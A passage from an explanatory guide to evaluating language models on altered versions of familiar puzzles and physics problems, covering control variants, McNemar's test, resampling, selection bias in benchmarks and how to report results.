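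Two ways of solving a problem can agree on a wrong answer if both rest on the same misreading. Each beam in Yang and Wang's problems had two sections of different strength, but the problems didn't say which strength applied at the join. Standard theory uses the weaker one. With the stronger one, 14 of the 20 overloaded beams could have carried their loads. Yang and Wang therefore ran a control that stated the rule. Anthropic's Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of the 20 beams, so the omission wasn't its main problem. The second solver should work from the finished problem text, not the first solver's equations. This would also catch some of the faulty answer keys found in physics benchmarks.

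A tester should record the canonical answer as a separate category of wrong answer before running any model, because after seeing the responses they will be tempted to read any odd answer as recall. The key for the altered locker problem would list 50 as correct and 10 as canonical, and count everything else as another error. If the known solution is a method, the canonical answer is whatever that method gives under the new conditions.

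People should solve the problem too, mainly because they find readings that the author missed. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted the extra answers they discovered while marking, people's scores on the original riddles rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. A small trial with people would probably have exposed many of these answers before the key was final.

Finally, testers should give the model each problem several times, in a new conversation each time and with the same settings. They should report pass@k alongside the average, since the two can differ widely. For example, Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% on the corrected HLE-Physics questions but had a pass@4 of 91.4%.

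Missing answers should be scored separately from wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer to 15 of Yang and Wang's 20 overloaded-beam problems, in ten cases because it reached the 45-minute time limit. Someone who needs an answer can reasonably count these as wrong, but they are not evidence that the model recalled the textbook solution.

### Control variants

A wrong answer to the altered locker problem could come from recall, difficulty or confusing wording. Test writers can tell these apart by adding a second version of both the original and the altered problem, with a new story and none of the familiar names. The lockers could become plant pots, with gardeners who put a flag in a pot or take it out.

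| | Familiar story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Original condition | 100 people and 100 lockers: 10 open | 100 gardeners and 100 pots: 10 flags |
| Altered condition | Two people and 100 lockers: 50 open | Two gardeners and 100 pots: 50 flags |

The two altered versions need the same calculation. If a model solves the flag version but fails the locker version, the calculation wasn't too hard for it.

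The retold original is needed because the new story might simply be clearer. Clearer wording should raise scores on both the original and the altered problems. Recall of the locker puzzle should help only on the originals and hurt on the altered problems. If retelling makes recall less likely, it should therefore raise scores on the altered problems and either lower scores on the originals or leave them unchanged.

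In technical subjects, the familiar name may be a single term, so a tester could give the equations for the self-propelled particle without calling it an active Brownian particle. If the altered condition is an unusual instruction, such as working in base 9, a comprehension check can also show whether the model understood it.

A retold problem may still be recognisable, and the opening-sentence test can check for this too. If a model is given only the fact that 100 plant pots stand in a row and answers that ten will have flags, it has recognised the original problem. Retelling also doesn't remove general habits. A model that treats every riddle as a trick question will treat a retold one the same way. To separate memory of a published answer from such habits, *Load-Bearing Context* suggests writing entirely new puzzles, in its case about extinct languages.

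### An example with 100 problems

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 altered problems twice, once in the familiar wording and once retold. It solves 70 of the familiar versions and 85 of the retold ones.

| | Retold version solved | Retold version failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar version solved | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Familiar version failed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The familiar wording lowered the score by 85 − 70 = 15 percentage points. The model failed 30 problems in their familiar form but solved 20 of them when they were retold, so it evidently could solve those 20. But it solved five other problems only in their familiar form, which suggests that some of the 20 were luck. The net figure of 15 allows for this by subtracting the five from the 20.

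McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 25 problems that the model solved in one form and not the other. If the wording made no difference, each of these would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. With the usual correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(|20-5|-1)^2}{20+5}=\frac{196}{25}=7.84.$$

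This gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 200 tests. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) sets out the exact calculation for 25 coin tosses, which gives 0.004. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) reports a split of 16 to 7 between two ways of answering science questions. For that split, the same formula gives 2.78 and a p-value of 0.095, which is too high to rule out chance.

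The totals of 70 and 85 aren't enough to run this test. They would also fit a split of 15 to 0, with a statistic of 13.07, or one of 30 to 15, with a statistic of 4.36. A published result should therefore include the four counts inside the table.

This result is clear but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 24 points. If the real effect were only 5 points, and the model still got just one of the two versions right on a quarter of the problems, a test would need nearly 800 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

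Repeated attempts don't replace extra problems. Suppose the model made ten attempts at each version and always got the same result. Treating these as 1,000 separate problems would turn the split into 200 to 50 and the statistic into 88.8, even though the extra attempts added no information. A better method is to draw 100 problems at random from the set, allowing repeats, keep all the attempts at each problem together, and calculate the effect. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results give the margin of error. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* resampled its 304 questions in this way. Variants of one riddle should also stay together.

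The wrong answers can now be sorted with the named canonical answer. Suppose they divide as follows.

| | Familiar wording | Retold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 85 |
| Canonical answer | 18 | 4 |
| Other wrong answer | 12 | 11 |

For the familiar wording, 18 of the 100 responses gave the canonical answer, a rate of 18%. Those 18 responses make up 60% of the 30 errors. Both figures are useful, but a report has to specify which one it uses, since the share among errors can rise simply because a model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

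When the problems were retold with a new story, the model gave 14 fewer canonical answers but made only one fewer error of any other kind, as we would expect if it had been recalling answers. If the retelling had mostly removed other errors, the familiar wording would still have been causing mistakes, but probably by confusing the model in some other way. The model may have given the four remaining canonical answers because it recognised the problems despite the new story, or because it made ordinary mistakes that happened to lead to the same number.

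### Problems selected because models fail them

All of this assumes that nobody chose the problems by looking at the model's answers. Suppose a model gives the canonical answer to 100 of 1,000 altered problems, and the tester keeps only those 100. The model failed 10% of the time, but its original answers score zero on the problems that were kept. Running the model again on those problems would help only if the failures were random. If the model consistently fails the same problems, it would fail nearly all of the 100 again, and a reader could wrongly conclude that it almost never notices a changed condition.

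Pan and colleagues selected the problems in CMT-Benchmark in a similar way. A problem went to another author for review once all four models available to the writers had failed it, so those models were bound to score low. In the published results, the four averaged 7.5% and the other 13 models averaged 12.6%. This selection may not explain the whole gap, because the 13 include GPT-5 and other stronger models. Neither average estimates how often models fail at condensed matter theory in general.

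*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warned that filtering a test against one model could overstate the test's difficulty for that model. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why a model's own vote on which questions to keep can never help it. If a benchmark keeps a question when fewer than half of four models solve it, and exactly one of the first three does, the fourth model's answer decides. The question stays only if the fourth model fails, so that model gets wrong every kept question that depended on its vote.

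On a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty persisted when the same models were tested with a different prompt format. When half of the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line also did slightly worse. Testing a different model from the same line as the one used for selection may therefore not remove the bias completely.

Malek and colleagues selected in both directions. Their instructions told writers to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer to an altered puzzle, and to try another edit if they didn't. They kept a retold version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Both rules widen the gap between the altered puzzles and the retold ones, so the improvement they measured may be partly a product of the selection. (A model that still recognises a retold puzzle pulls the gap the other way.)

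Reviewing only a model's apparent failures, as Ansari and colleagues did on four of their six physics benchmarks, creates the opposite bias. It removes faulty questions that the model was marked wrong on, but keeps any question whose faulty key matched the model's answer. Also checking a random sample of the answers marked correct would show how much this bias matters.

The simplest remedy is to choose the problems before seeing any model's answers. A collection of known failures is still useful for studying how models go wrong, as long as its authors say how many candidate problems they tried and rejected.

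### Marking answers and reading the reasoning

Marking only the final answer takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it gives credit for a right answer reached by a wrong method, as in o1's argument about the chameleons. It also can't distinguish a model that missed the change from one that noticed it.

Yang and Wang found an example of the second kind. In their main test, three models accepted 74 impossible designs. In 27 of those replies, the model either wrote that the load or speed was over the limit or gave a limit lower than that load or speed, but still reported the problem as "solved". A program that checked only the status would have missed the contradiction, though an engineer reading the reply might have noticed it.

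Judging the reasoning introduces its own errors, especially if the judge knows whether the answer was right. Before a language model judged how much of the program an AI agent had understood, Benkraouda and colleagues removed the agent's submitted string, the correct string and any sign of success. The judge also had to quote a specific step for every point it awarded. It agreed with a human expert on 53 of 60 decisions and was too strict in six of the other seven. The agreement is good, but it is based on one expert and 15 runs.

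Researchers should set the standards for a judge in advance. Yang and Wang required 85% agreement before they would rely fully on their automatic classification of replies. In one important category, the second coder agreed on only 32 of 38 replies (84%), so they reported the check as partial support.

For most tests, a sensible compromise is to mark every final answer automatically and have people read the reasoning behind a random sample of answers, both correct and wrong.

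### Publishing, withholding and generating variants

Publishing the altered problems lets other researchers find mistakes in the answer key, but it also lets the problems into training data, where an altered problem can become canonical itself, as the car-wash question did.

A tester can get some of the benefits of both publishing and withholding a test by writing all the pairs in the same way, publishing a random half, and holding back the rest. If a later model does much better on the published half, it has probably trained on those problems.

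Generating test problems automatically provides a steady supply of new ones. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) draws from more than $10^{15}$ possible problems for each task, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact problem before. For puzzles such as Sudoku, it uses solvers that either confirm there is only one valid answer or list every valid answer.

A model can still have seen the method for solving a new problem. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, because they regard a general strategy learned from similar problems as part of the ability they want to measure. A test for recall has to be stricter, because if a program varied only the number of lockers and people together, a model that had memorized the rule of counting the perfect squares would solve every new problem it produced.

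The program needs to vary the condition that the known method depends on, such as how many people walk past 100 lockers, and then reject the cases in which the answer doesn't change. With 98 people, the number of open lockers is still ten, although locker 99 is open instead of locker 100.

### What the scores license

A high score on the original problems doesn't support a claim about how a model handles changed versions. Scores on altered problems that keep the familiar wording better indicate how a model will respond when someone asks a changed question without mentioning the change.

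A low score on those problems can understate what the model is able to do, however. In Yang and Wang's main test, Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 overloaded beams. Yet it solved all 20 of the beams that were within their limits, and it calculated the limit accurately whenever they asked for it separately. They then wrote 40 new impossible designs and 40 possible ones. Asked only whether each load or speed could be reached, Opus 5 got all 80 right. (These aren't famous problems, so the original errors weren't recall of a canonical answer, but they were failures to use an ability that the model had.)

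A tester can look for the same thing by repeating the altered problems with a warning, such as "This may differ from a problem you know, so use the conditions as stated." The warning should not name the changed condition, because that would give away part of the solution. If the warning restores most of the lost accuracy, the model could solve the problems but wasn't doing so without it. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, or it may still be falling back on the familiar answer despite the warning. The retold version helps to distinguish between these two explanations.

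The warning should go with the original problems too, since such instructions can make a model pedantic about ordinary questions. Yang and Wang saw a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which rejected 19 of the 20 overloaded beams but also flagged 18 of 38 valid designs as impossible. They also found that prompt changes which increased correct rejections on their original beams didn't do so consistently on new designs, so a warning needs testing on problems that its author didn't use to write it.

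A report on the imaginary model could present its results like this, with invented figures for the originals and the warning.

| Version | Correct | Canonical but wrong | Other error or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | | 4% |
| Original, retold | 90% | | 10% |
| Altered, familiar wording | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Altered, familiar wording with warning | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Altered, retold | 85% | 4% | 11% |

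These figures would support the conclusion that the model usually solves the altered problems, but that their familiar wording misleads it in roughly one case in seven, and that a warning prevents most of those errors. They would not show that the model "can't reason" or "only memorises", and the 96% would not show that it reasons reliably.

The report should also give the exact prompts, the model version, the reasoning setting and how the problems were chosen, because changing any of these could affect the figures. The 18% rate applies only to altered problems, so it doesn't show how often the error would affect an ordinary user.
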